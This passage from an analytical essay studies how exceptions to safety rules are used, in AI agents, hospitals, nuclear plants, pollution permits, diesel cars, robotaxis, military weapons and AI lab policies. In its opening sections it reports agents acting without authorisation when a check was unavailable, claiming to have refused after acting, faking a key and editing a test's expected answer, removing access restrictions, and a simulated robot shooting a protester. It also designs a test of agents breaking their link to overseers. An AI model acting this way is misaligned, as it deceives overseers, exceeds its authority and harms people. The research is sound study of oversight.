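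An agent can recognise a fault and still carry on. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked.

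Scores on tool failures alone were often better, though they ranged from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. On the task pairs where they could complete the working version, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped every time the tool failed. Conflicting evidence, such as a file dated 2024 that a registry lists as 2025, was the hardest category, averaging 28%. This fits Kraishan's result, since a failed tool usually produces an error message and a contradiction doesn't. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

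When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had already returned the evidence. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that the tool for verifying a transfer was missing, then sent $500 without authorisation. In effect, they applied an unwritten exception that lets an agent skip a check when it is unavailable. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have refused, it carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. The agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to report.

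### Events that nobody planned for

Tool failures are predictable enough to write rules for, but agents also meet events that no rule covers. In a simulation from November 2026, GPT-5.6 controlled a delivery robot and shot a protester in 21 of 30 runs, while three other models never shot anyone. Based on those 30 runs, GPT-5.6's true rate in that scene is estimated to be between about 52% and 83%. The other models' results suggest that the scene alone didn't determine the outcome. The simulation is evidence about how far an agent may go in an unexpected situation, but not about false reports or triggers that agents bring about themselves.

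### Whether agents cause the failure

In almost all of these experiments, researchers introduced the fault themselves. The agent never had a working tool that it would have benefited from breaking, so the experiments didn't test whether it would break one.

Some findings come close to an agent breaking a working link to gain a permission. In one of Matter's early trials, SetupX needed a secret key that wasn't available, so it invented one, built a replacement package that returned it and changed the expected answer in the test to match. The agent created the condition that a check was looking for, although that condition was a success, not a failure. Some of the agents that Jha and colleagues studied changed access settings to remove a restriction that blocked their task, but they did so after an error had already occurred. Deliberately causing a failure takes at least one more step, because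 the agent has to connect the failure with what the exception allows. The simple grid agent that avoided asking its parents a question did learn to leave a trigger in place, but its environment had only a handful of squares.

A direct test would give an agent a task, a tool for reaching its overseer and some ordinary way to damage or neglect that tool. In one version, the agent may proceed if the connection is lost, and in the other it must stop. The tool's log would record every failure. Agents sometimes break things by accident, so the failure rate in the second version serves as a baseline, and any increase over it in the first version is an estimate of what the exception adds. The test should also count failures that the agent could have repaired and didn't.

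Small effects would take many runs to detect. If the connection failed in 2% of runs in one version and 5% in the other, the experiment would need about 600 runs of each version for a good chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would cost less than $3,000 in total at the prices Jha and colleagues paid, which were $0.18 to $2.38 a run depending on the model.

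## How human operators behave under similar exceptions

Hospitals, nuclear plants and factories have worked under exceptions to safety rules for uncertain or degraded conditions for decades. Some log every use, and these logs cover far more cases than any experiment on AI agents. However, nobody designed the logs to test incentives. They show how often people used an exception and sometimes the reason they gave, but rarely whether anyone wanted the conditions that allowed it.

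### Emergency access to patient records

Hospital record systems commonly use staff roles to decide who may open which records. A nurse on a surgical ward, for example, can open the records of patients on that ward. Staff often need records that their role doesn't cover, so many systems add an exception, sometimes called "breaking the glass". A staff member without permission gives a reason, and the system opens the record and logs the details. There is a strong case for giving access first and reviewing it afterwards. If an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin, a doctor who has to wait for an administrator may find out too late, whereas a wrongly opened record harms the patient's privacy.

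Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such an exception. They found its uses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was so large and the reasons recorded in it were so often ready-made or uninformative.

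The use doesn't show that staff were snooping, because much of it could have come from ordinary care that the role rules didn't cover, such as a nurse covering another ward or a doctor taking a call about a former patient. But staff trigger the exception by stating that they need the record, so the log entry is the same whether or not the claim is true.

An exception that lets staff open restricted records can become routine without anyone abusing it. Staff meet a case that the access rules missed, use the exception, and get the record in seconds. The next time, they use it sooner, because asking an administrator for wider access takes longer. Administrators hear no complaints, so they have little reason to fix the rules, and new staff learn the exception as the normal way to open a record.

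Frequent use of an exception, even honest use, also makes misuse less likely to be caught. Suppose staff open 300,000 records a month and a privacy officer has time to check 300 of those openings. If one opening in 1,000 uses the exception, the officer can check every use. If one in ten does, there are 30,000 uses and the officer can check 1% of them. The chance of detection, d, has fallen from 1 to 0.01, so the penalty would have to be 100 times larger to deter a snooper as much as before.

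Some rules call for more checking in response. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats log analysis as the main control over emergency access, because no access policy can anticipate every emergency. *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, a checklist from Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, says all care providers must follow up their logs systematically. This only helps if there are few enough entries for someone to read.

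Norwegian guidance instead uses the "decision-based" access described in *Fact sheet 14*. Someone must decide to provide care to a particular patient before anyone opens that patient's record, so access depends more on involvement with the patient than on job title. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, Røstad's doctoral thesis, also set out to base access rules on what healthcare actually requires. This is close to Achmiz's advice to rewrite a rule once real exceptions turn up, and it should leave the auditor fewer honest uses of the exception to review. Staff could still record a care decision just to open a file, but a care decision with no appointment, test or treatment around it stands out more than a reason picked from a menu usually does.

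### Nuclear plants with equipment out of service

The licence of every US power reactor includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that has to work. Most safety functions have two redundant sets of equipment, called trains, so that one can fail without the function being lost. If a train stops working, the specifications let the plant keep running for a limited "completion time", often 72 hours or 7 days. If the operators haven't restored the train by then, they generally have to shut the reactor down.

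The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model specifications, such as *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2004), with companion volumes of "Bases" that explain them. *Definition of "Operational Convenience"*, a paper by the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force, reports that under the Bases, the completion times apply when equipment breaks and also when a plant deliberately takes it out of service for reasons such as testing, preventive maintenance, repairs and investigating problems.

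Operators who take equipment out of service for planned maintenance trigger the exception themselves, with the regulator's permission, and this makes sense. Suppose that without maintenance a pump train would be broken 2% of the time. Planned work takes it out of service 0.5% of the time and cuts breakdowns to 1%. The train is now unavailable 1.5% of the time, and a third of that is deliberate. A regulator who counted only self-caused outages would rate this plant below one that did no maintenance.

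The Bases also bar plants from entering the exception on purpose for "operational convenience", which is much harder to define. A 1987 NRC letter to plant owners equated it with routinely and voluntarily removing redundant equipment from service when alternatives existed that would have kept it working. Later model texts kept that explanation in one place and dropped it in another, leaving the phrase undefined there. The task force found several inspection reports that cited convenience although no plant had routinely disabled redundant equipment. It also objected that inspectors were treating the Bases as requirements, even though the phrase does not appear in the specifications themselves.

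The task force represents the plants, which gain from a narrow definition, but its objection to the wording is reasonable. In the Bases, the acceptable reasons "include, but are not limited to" those listed. NRC guidance for inspectors bars plants from declaring working equipment inoperable except for maintenance and other activities "consistent with, but limited to" the same list. An inspector and a plant manager could therefore honestly disagree about whether an entry was allowed. The term was contentious enough that the task force agreed at a meeting with the NRC to arrange a workshop on it. In its paper, the task force proposed restoring the 1987 explanation and deleting the partial list of reasons, although its replacement text still contains the list.

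The trigger can also be unclear. In April 1980 the NRC wrote to all power reactor licensees about a possible misunderstanding of the word "operable", whose meaning determines whether a completion time starts.

These documents don't show how often plants use the exception or how often they do so for bad reasons. The task force reported "several instances" of disputed citations, which is evidence that the boundary is unclear but only weak evidence of how plants behave.

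A time limit is weak if operators can keep restarting it. The NRC's training material refers operators to section 1.3 of the model specifications for guidance on completion times. Under that section, the clock for a problem starts when the plant enters it. A second failure of the same kind doesn't normally restart the clock and can at most extend it briefly.

Moving between different problems is harder to stop. One of the section's examples has two functions, X and Y. The plant has 7 days to restore a train of X and 72 hours to restore a train of Y. Suppose X's train goes out of service on day 0 and Y's on day 6. Workers restore X on day 6.5 and take it out again on day 8. They restore Y on day 8.5, within its 72 hours, and X now has until day 15. If they carry on like this, they never exceed a time limit, even though some of the plant's equipment is always out of service.

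An older version of the example prevented this with an additional limit of 10 days from when the plant first failed to meet the overall requirement. A later version removed that limit. It states that alternating like this would be inconsistent with the basis of the completion times, and it requires the plant to have administrative controls on the total time. The fixed limit is easier to check, because an inspector needs only one date and doesn't have to ask why a train was out of service. The newer version allows for two genuine failures that happen to overlap, but it depends more on the plant's own procedures.

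### Pollution during startup, shutdown and malfunction

A factory's air permit sets limits for normal operation. Emissions can exceed these limits when a plant starts up, shuts down or breaks down, partly because pollution controls need a constant high temperature to work properly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the surplus "excess emissions". From the 1970s, many states excused these emissions automatically, allowed an official to excuse them, or gave the firm an affirmative defence, which let it avoid penalties by proving that certain conditions held.

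*Understanding Excess Emissions from Industrial Facilities* (Zirogiannis, Hollingsworth and Konisky, 2018) describes the EPA's early policy on exemptions for excess emissions. In 1977 the EPA told states that automatic exemptions were not allowed, but it didn't make enforcing this a priority. Its memoranda of 1982 and 1983 distinguished unavoidable malfunctions, which states could excuse, from scheduled startups and shutdowns, which it regarded as part of normal operation because firms could predict them. This distinction is sensible, since a firm chooses when to schedule a shutdown.

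Texas has the best records. Since 2003, facilities there have had to report any excess release above a threshold within 24 hours, and they have two more weeks to submit a final report with the cause. Zirogiannis and colleagues used the state's data to total the excess emissions of its major facilities from 2004 to 2015:

| Pollutant | Excess emissions (tons) | Compared with permitted emissions | Share from unscheduled events |
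|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 123,823 | 1.8% | 83% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 104,202 | 7.5% | 73% |
| Carbon monoxide | 89,202 | 2.0% | 57% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 20,277 | 0.5% | 43% |

Some industries used the exception much more than others. Plants that process natural gas liquids released excess sulphur dioxide equal to 58% of their permitted emissions. Most events were small, but in most years and industries the largest 5% released more than all the others combined. Between 2002 and 2016, the six refineries with the most excess carbon monoxide released 77% of the refinery total and accounted for 35% of the events.

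*Excess emissions*, a 2022 review by Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis, puts the total at about 3,400 excess emissions events a year. The same facilities tend to rank high over time: those in the top 5% for excess emissions relative to routine ones in 2006–2012 were, on average, in the 81st percentile in 2013–2019. In any given year, 56% of reporting firms had no excess emissions.

The firms reported the causes themselves. Zirogiannis and colleagues sorted the descriptions by the words that tend to appear together, and found that weather such as lightning, floods and hurricanes made up just over 10% of the text. The review takes this to mean that about 10% of events were due to unavoidable weather. Some of the other 90% may have been unavoidable too, since equipment such as a compressor can fail in good weather even at a well-run plant.

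The recurrence of the same firms is the most suggestive part of this evidence. Some companies may leave equipment in poor repair because the exception makes breakdowns cheap, but some plants may just be old or run difficult processes. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether events become rarer when the exception becomes less generous. According to the Hollingsworth review, no study had examined how enforcement affects the number of events.

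Other evidence suggests that polluters do respond to enforcement. The review cites Shimshack and Ward's finding that industrial facilities keep their discharges into water below the permitted level to allow for possible accidents. It also cites research in which polluters behaved strategically around air-quality monitors. Neither finding shows that a firm caused a malfunction. The Texas records don't show deliberate evasion like that of carmakers who used diesel software to weaken emissions controls outside official tests.

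The upward trend in excess emissions also doesn't show whether enforcement works. A spokesperson for the Texas regulator told The Texas Tribune (2023) that "tremendous" industrial growth explained the trend, and that the agency had increased its rate of enforcement. If both are true, enforcement could be working even as total excess emissions rise.

The Texas figures are also self-reported, and they are less reliable than their precision suggests. Zirogiannis and colleagues recount that field measurements in 2000 put some highly reactive compounds from petrochemical plants at 10 to 100 times the amounts in the state's inventory. The gap covers routine emissions as well as events, and poor estimates could explain it without any lying.

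People who live nearby bear the harm. *The health consequences of excess emissions* (Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis, 2021) linked excess emissions to higher local pollution and more deaths among elderly people. The 2018 work estimated $148 million of health damage in 2015, counting only deaths from fine particles. This resembles the robot example, in which the robot makes more deliveries while the people in the aisle bear the risk.

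### How the exemption lost its safeguards

*Sierra Club v. EPA* (2008), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how an exemption in the federal rules on hazardous air pollutants grew. In 1994 the EPA exempted facilities from the numerical limits during startup, shutdown and malfunction, though they still had a general duty to minimise emissions. To avoid a blanket exemption, the EPA also required each facility to write and follow a plan for these periods. State authorities had to approve the plan, and the public could read it.

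The EPA then removed these safeguards in stages:

- In 2002 it took the plans out of the permits, so they no longer needed prior approval, and the public could see them only on request.
- In 2003 it required members of the public to make a "specific and reasonable" request.
- In 2006 it dropped the requirement that facilities follow their own plans, and the public could then see a plan only if a permitting authority had chosen to obtain it.

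The exemption had hardly changed in twelve years, but by 2006 a facility could break its own plan without breaking the rule. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the exemption, and the EPA replied that the deadline for objecting to the 1994 rule had passed long ago. The court ruled that the exemption was open to challenge again because the EPA had removed nearly all the limits on it.

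The law defines an emission standard as one that limits emissions "on a continuous basis". The EPA argued that the general duty and the numerical limits together covered every hour of the year. The court held that the general duty didn't meet the law's requirements for hazardous pollutants, so no valid standard applied while a facility used the exemption. It struck down the exemption, with one of the three judges dissenting. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2010, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

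### Where the pollution rules stand in 2026

EPA's *Emissions During Periods of Startup, Shutdown, & Malfunction (SSM)* lists changes up to January 2025 in the agency's policy on exceptions in state plans. In 2015 the EPA told 36 states to remove their exemptions and defences, in 2020 it said states could have them, and in 2021 it returned to the 2015 policy.

In *Environ Comm FL Elec Power v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit partly struck down the EPA's 2015 demand. *EPA's New SSM Memo* (2026), by Baker Botts, a law firm that advises industry, explains that the court left open whether automatic exemptions belong in state plans. It held that the EPA first had to find it "necessary or appropriate" for the limits in question to be the kind that must apply continuously. The court upheld the parts of the demand aimed at provisions that restrict enforcement too broadly and at defences that block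 only some remedies, such as fines.

On 12 June 2026, EPA's *Partial Withdrawals of Findings of Failure to Submit State Implementation Plan* lifted the affected findings against six air agencies. Four state agencies still had to revise their plans, according to *Power Plant Startup, Shutdown, and Malfunction Rule* (2026), a page by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. Under a non-binding EPA memo of 1 September 2026, the agency will generally presume when reviewing state plans that a limit must apply continuously if the state relies on it to meet air-quality standards, but the state can argue otherwise.

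The memo also accepts separate limits for startup and shutdown. This looks like the most promising arrangement, because a plant still has a limit to meet during startup. In the payoff condition, E stays closer to R than under a full exemption, so a firm gains less from an extra startup.

A separate defence for emergencies is back in force in the operating permits that large polluters must hold. The EPA abolished it in 2023, but the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in September 2025. Mondaq's *EPA Restores Title V Affirmative Defense Protections* reports that a rule of 1 June 2026 restored the old text. The defence covers "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable events beyond the control of the source", which is one of several legal limits that stop operators from relying on emergencies they caused themselves. The EPA says facilities may demonstrate that an unavoidable emergency caused the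 release. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the failure, which is better than asking a regulator to prove neglect from outside.

The changes haven't all gone in one direction. On 27 August 2025, nine days before the court ruling, the EPA (2025) signed a rule removing an affirmative defence from the hazardous-pollutant standards for makers of polyether polyols, which are used to make polyurethane foam.

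### Normalisation of deviance

The hospital log could have filled up without anyone choosing to cheat. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. The shuttle broke up because hot gas burned past the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

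In Vaughan's account, NASA and the company that made the boosters drifted towards the disaster over several years. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals, but an early flight came back with damage. Engineers investigated, found an explanation and a margin of safety, and judged the risk acceptable. When damage appeared again, it was familiar, and when it went a little further, they explained that too. Each step looked reasonable given the one before, but few of the engineers would have accepted the final position at the start.

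Diane Vaughan expected NASA's documents and her interviews to show that managers broke rules to keep to a schedule, but she found that people mostly followed procedure. In 1985, NASA put a constraint on launches because of damage to a seal. Managers then formally waived it for six flights in a row before the Challenger launch. Waivers were an approved procedure at NASA, so each one was an exception invoked correctly, even if it looks to an outsider like a broken rule. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found a similar history with foam that broke off the fuel tank.

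Using an exception many times without an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 flights in a row without one. Likewise, if a warehouse robot has entered the aisle 24 times without a signal and hit nobody, that is very little evidence that its exception is safe.

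Critics have a strong objection based on the night before the launch. Engineers at the booster company recommended against launching in such cold weather, NASA managers pushed back, and the company's own managers overruled their engineers. Somebody did make a decision, after the danger had been raised. Vaughan replies that the managers were applying their usual standards of evidence, which required numbers the engineers didn't have. That may be true, but this reasoning makes it hard to say when a person is responsible for anything. Drift seems to explain the years before the launch better than it explains that night.

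The idea also comes from cases that ended in disaster. Sociologists rarely study organisations that drifted in the same way without a disaster, so the cases can't show how often drift leads to harm. After an accident, it is easy to find a series of small concessions in almost any organisation.

If people calculate whether to use an exception, they should use it less when the penalty rises or the benefit shrinks. If they drift into using it, their use should keep growing while both stay the same, and a fine might do less than a review by someone who never learned the local habits. The hospital log fits drift, though a single snapshot can't show whether use grew. The EPA's removal of the safeguards looks like drift because each change went only a little further than the last, but the agency made the changes in public over the objections of environmental groups, so it must have noticed them.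 Nobody has the enforcement data that would show which explanation fits Texas.

### People and AI agents compared

None of the studies put people and AI agents under the same exception. Even where both were measured, the tasks differed.

| Contrast | People and firms | AI agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of interference | Often physical work, with witnesses | Often a single command | Argued |
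| Fear of sanctions | Enforcement changes how firms behave | A fine matters only if it reaches the agent's score or instructions | Measured for firms, argued for agents |
| Professional norms | Training, licences, colleagues | Character training and written rules | Measured for agents, argued for people |
| Fatigue | Attention fades during a shift | Limits can drop out of view on long tasks | Measured for agents, argued for people |
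| Speed | Repairs and approvals take hours or days | Many actions a minute | Argued |
| Identical copies | Firms differ greatly from each other | Copies of one model tend to act alike | Measured separately |
| Records of reasoning | Short entries, often uninformative | Long text, sometimes misleading | Measured separately |
| Sensitivity to reward | Conscience and reputation also count | Training can change behaviour quickly | Measured for agents, contrast argued |

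**Effort and speed.** A warehouse worker who wants the signal to fail has to take out a battery or move a transmitter, and a colleague may be watching. An agent that controls the network settings could do it with a one-line change. This difference matters most for causing a trigger. Falsely reporting one takes little effort for either, since a nurse can pick an untrue reason from a menu as easily as an agent can write one. A 72-hour limit suits a crew that has to find and fit a part, but an agent that acts every ten seconds would take about 26,000 actions in that time, so a limit copied from a human rule could be far too generous.

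People can fear a penalty they have never received. A model in training responds only to its score, but in use a clear written rule can have some of the same effect as fear, as the direct ban on fake packages did in Matter's tests. Reward can quickly undo a rule, however. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, 60 steps of training largely undid the harm rule. No comparable figure exists for nurses or plant operators, but it would be surprising if a bonus changed their conduct that much so quickly.

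Professional norms don't always discourage the use of an exception. A doctor's duty to the patient can be a strong reason to open a record without permission, and the engineers Vaughan studied were conscientious by the standards of their workplace. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained also used their harm rule to make excuses. Fatigue in people and the loss of a rule from an AI agent's view differ mainly in their remedies. Restoring the missing rule ended the violations in one of the experiments by Ying and colleagues, but a nurse at the end of a double shift usually knows the rule already, so a reminder is less likely to help.

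If one of a company's 1,000 workers fakes lost signals, the problem is small but hard to find. An auditor who checks 20 workers at random has a 2% chance of picking that worker. If the company replaces its workers with 1,000 copies of a model that fakes lost signals, the problem is up to a thousand times larger, but checking any one copy could expose it. Real copies behave less uniformly because their situations and outputs vary. The closest measurement of how uniformly they behave comes from a small file-recovery task by Ying and colleagues, in which most models either always broke a visible rule or never did. Texas firms also differ widely, so an inspector who finds one badly kept refinery learns less about the next one than an auditor learns about other copies of a model by checking one.

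A hospital log might hold a few words for each use of the exception, while an agent's chain of thought can run to pages. This text is useful, but it can mislead a small monitoring model, and an agent's final message often leaves things out. The larger advantage of studying agents is that researchers can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times, with and without the exception. An equivalent test of factories would require many states to keep the records that Texas keeps, and then some of those states to change their exceptions while others did not.

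## Companies and armed forces that write exceptions into machines and policies

A refinery that reports a malfunction relies on an exemption that a state wrote, but a carmaker can write its own into the engine software, choose the sensor reading that triggers it and save money whenever it applies. Armed forces and AI developers similarly write many of the rules for their own machines and decide when the exceptions apply. The warehouse robot had to drive a longer route to lose its signal, whereas whoever writes the trigger can make the exception apply more often by changing a number before the machine leaves the factory.

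### Diesel cars and ordinary weather

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. To reduce them, many cars feed part of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature. The recirculated exhaust also leaves soot in the valve and pipes that carry it, so a carmaker that recirculates less can expect fewer repairs.

A 2007 EU regulation bans defeat devices, which are parts of a car's design that sense something, such as temperature or speed, and weaken the emission controls in conditions that drivers can normally expect. The ban has an exception for devices that the car needs to protect its engine against damage or accident and to operate safely. Software can't measure need, so the manufacturers themselves chose which sensor readings would trigger the exception.

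Volkswagen wrote an exception based on outside temperature into its cars' software. According to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Court of Justice of EU rules Volkswagen's software update illegal*, cars with this software met European standards only between 15 and 33 °C. Outside that range, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the share of recirculated exhaust fell linearly, reaching zero at 5 °C and 43 °C. At 10 °C, a car recirculated about half the usual share. The share also fell to zero as altitude rose from 1,000 to 1,250 metres. The official laboratory test of the time ran at 20 to 30 °C, so a car could pass it without triggering the exception.

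Suppose an engine needs protection only in severe frost, during 1% of driving hours, but the software's trigger covers 60% of them. The manufacturer has raised q from 0.01 to 0.60 although the weather is the same, and c is close to zero because the change required only a different threshold in the software.

Volkswagen had introduced the temperature window to replace earlier software that EU law prohibited. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the German Federal Office for Motor Vehicles had authorised the update after concluding that it was not a prohibited defeat device. On cold days the condition for the exception was met, so checking the temperature would not have helped. The important check was whether the 15 °C threshold had anything to do with protecting the engine.

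The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exception over several years. In December 2020, in a case about software that recognised the approval test, it held that preventing the engine from ageing or clogging does not justify a defeat device. On 14 July 2022, in *GSMB Invest* (2022) and two related judgments, it found that the temperature window was in principle a prohibited defeat device, since temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU. A manufacturer could still rely on the exception if the device was strictly necessary to avoid an immediate risk of damage serious enough to make driving dangerous. But a device that had to run for most of the year under normal conditions would still not qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

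This last test could be useful for other exceptions, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. An inspector only has to check how often the exception's conditions are met in ordinary use. A warehouse robot whose "lost signal" exception applies for 60% of its shift would fail, whether the robot, the operator or the building caused the problem.

In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case that the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe had brought against the German state. Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge* reports that the court repeated the standard of "immediate risks" and held that such groups must be able to challenge a car's approval in national courts. Nakanishi (2024), in *Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, explains that the German court had also asked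 how to assess the need for a defeat device, and was told that a car needs one only if no other technical solution could have avoided the risk when the authority approved the car. This condition stops a company from creating its own grounds for the exception, for example by fitting a cheap part that clogs easily and then citing the clogging as its reason for turning the controls down.

In March 2023 the court added that buyers of cars with unlawful defeat devices must have a right to compensation. This raises F and gives people other than the regulator a reason to look for these devices.

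The diesel cases are the closest documented example of software that turns off a safeguard under conditions its maker defined. They establish what the law allowed, but not that engineers chose 15 °C to escape the emissions limits. A regulator accepted the company's reading, and because cold exhaust leaves more deposits, some engineers may have sincerely believed that the engine needed the protection. Motivated reasoning would have led them to the same threshold as a deliberate plan, so the threshold alone doesn't show their intent.

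### Driverless cars that stopped to ask

A company can also make its fallback cautious, which may burden other people. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. When a car's software is uncertain, it can send its choice to a person on the company's response team for confirmation before acting.

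Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some blocking intersections. Waymo told the fleet to park and brought it back to the depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company resumed service on Sunday evening.

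Having uncertain cars ask a person for help works well when requests are rare and have unrelated causes. A blackout makes many cars request help at the same time. Suppose 50 people can each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in total. If 80 requests arrive each minute, nearly every car waits only seconds. If 150 arrive, less than twice as many, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After half an hour it holds 1,500 requests, and a car that asks then will wait 15 minutes.

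Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the scale of the disruption concerning in a report by Fortune (2025). The report also explains that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of cars stopping at once at busy junctions can get in the way of buses and ambulances. The company's safety record would still look perfect because none of its cars hit anything.

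Waymo responded by changing the software. O'Kane (2025), in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*, reports that the update should help the cars get past disabled lights "more decisively" by giving them more information about regional outages. This is a good approach, because knowing about a district-wide outage helps explain why a signal is dark. But a company could also reduce the number of requests by lowering the confidence a car needs before it goes ahead, and a company whose cars have just blocked traffic across a city has reason to make them report less uncertainty. A count of requests can't distinguish between these changes, but comparing collisions and near misses per thousand dark signals before and after the update would help.

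The 7,000 crossings are not strong evidence by themselves. Even if by "successful" Waymo means that there were no collisions, the true rate could be as high as about one collision in 2,300 crossings. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, has argued in a commentary that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents, including its cars' failures to stop for school buses.

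### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

A weapon that stops because its radio has failed may cause its side to lose a battle, which is worse than a stopped taxi blocking a road. The US Department of Defense's rules for its own weapons therefore have to cover what a machine may do when nobody can communicate with it.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets when communications were degraded or lost. If an operator picked three radar sites and the link failed after the first strike, the drone could still attack the other two, but not a fourth that it found on the way. Losing the link brought no new permissions, so the rule created no incentive to lose it.

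The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that version, has no such sentence. It mentions "communications degradation" only in its definition of a failure, in a list with jamming, coding errors and human error. Weapons must keep the probability and consequences of failures low, but the definition adds that keeping them low does not mean "never engaging targets". The 2023 version still has the more general requirement, described earlier, that weapons end an engagement that overruns or get further input.

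Part of the old rule survives in the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon only engages targets an operator has selected. If a drone attacks only its operator's chosen targets while the link holds but chooses its own when the link fails, it also has an autonomous mode. The directive requires senior officials to approve weapons with both modes, once before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 the department told designers not to build semi-autonomous drones that way, but since 2023 it has mostly relied on senior officials to decide whether to allow such designs.

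One exemption from this approval covers autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against equipment, provided that an operator supervises them. By definition, operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement even if such a weapon has failed. Under a strict reading, a weapon that nobody can reach after jamming no longer fits the exemption. The definition could also be read more generously as a requirement on the design, which the weapon would still meet because it was designed with a way to intervene.

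The enemy can also trigger a weapon's exception by jamming the radio. Jamming benefits the enemy if the drones go home when they lose contact, but there is less reason to jam drones that would then attack on their own, which gives the side that owns them an argument for the looser fallback. That side can also cut contact itself, and a commander may have good reason to do so because radio transmissions reveal positions.

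### The waiver for urgent military need

The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which it doesn't define. The four officials who can request a waiver are the same four who would otherwise carry out the reviews, though they can't grant it themselves.

The waiver removes only the senior review, which is less than its critics sometimes imply. The separate legal review remains, as does the requirement to end an engagement that goes beyond its limits. However, the senior reviewers verify before fielding that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that operators understand it. Without them, compliance with the other requirements depends more on the military service that wants the weapon.

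Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes and notes that the 2012 version also had it. The waiver's practical effect is hard to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had the features that call for a review or any such weapon had received a waiver. Nobody outside the department could tell which, though a public count of waivers, even without the weapons' names, would have settled the question.

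War can trigger an exception, and although officials rarely control that alone, they do control how early they ask for a weapon. An armed service that starts a programme two years late will have a real and urgent need by the end of it.

### AI safety policies that depend on competitors

Some AI developers publish policies on the safeguards a model needs before they train it further or release it. They write, interpret and amend these policies themselves. The urgent need that would justify an exception to these policies comes from other companies.

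In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, it must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August of that year it said it would revise the framework.

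Anthropic's earlier policy matched safeguards to levels of capability and, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause development. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, defined as roughly a doubling.

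In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, though the policy adds that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

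Anthropic justifies this by arguing that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If the careful developers stop and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models. The argument is strongest if the pausing company is more careful than its rivals and its pause would not lead governments or other companies to act. But each company is likely to think well of its own precautions, and it is hard to know how a pause would affect everyone else before someone tries one.

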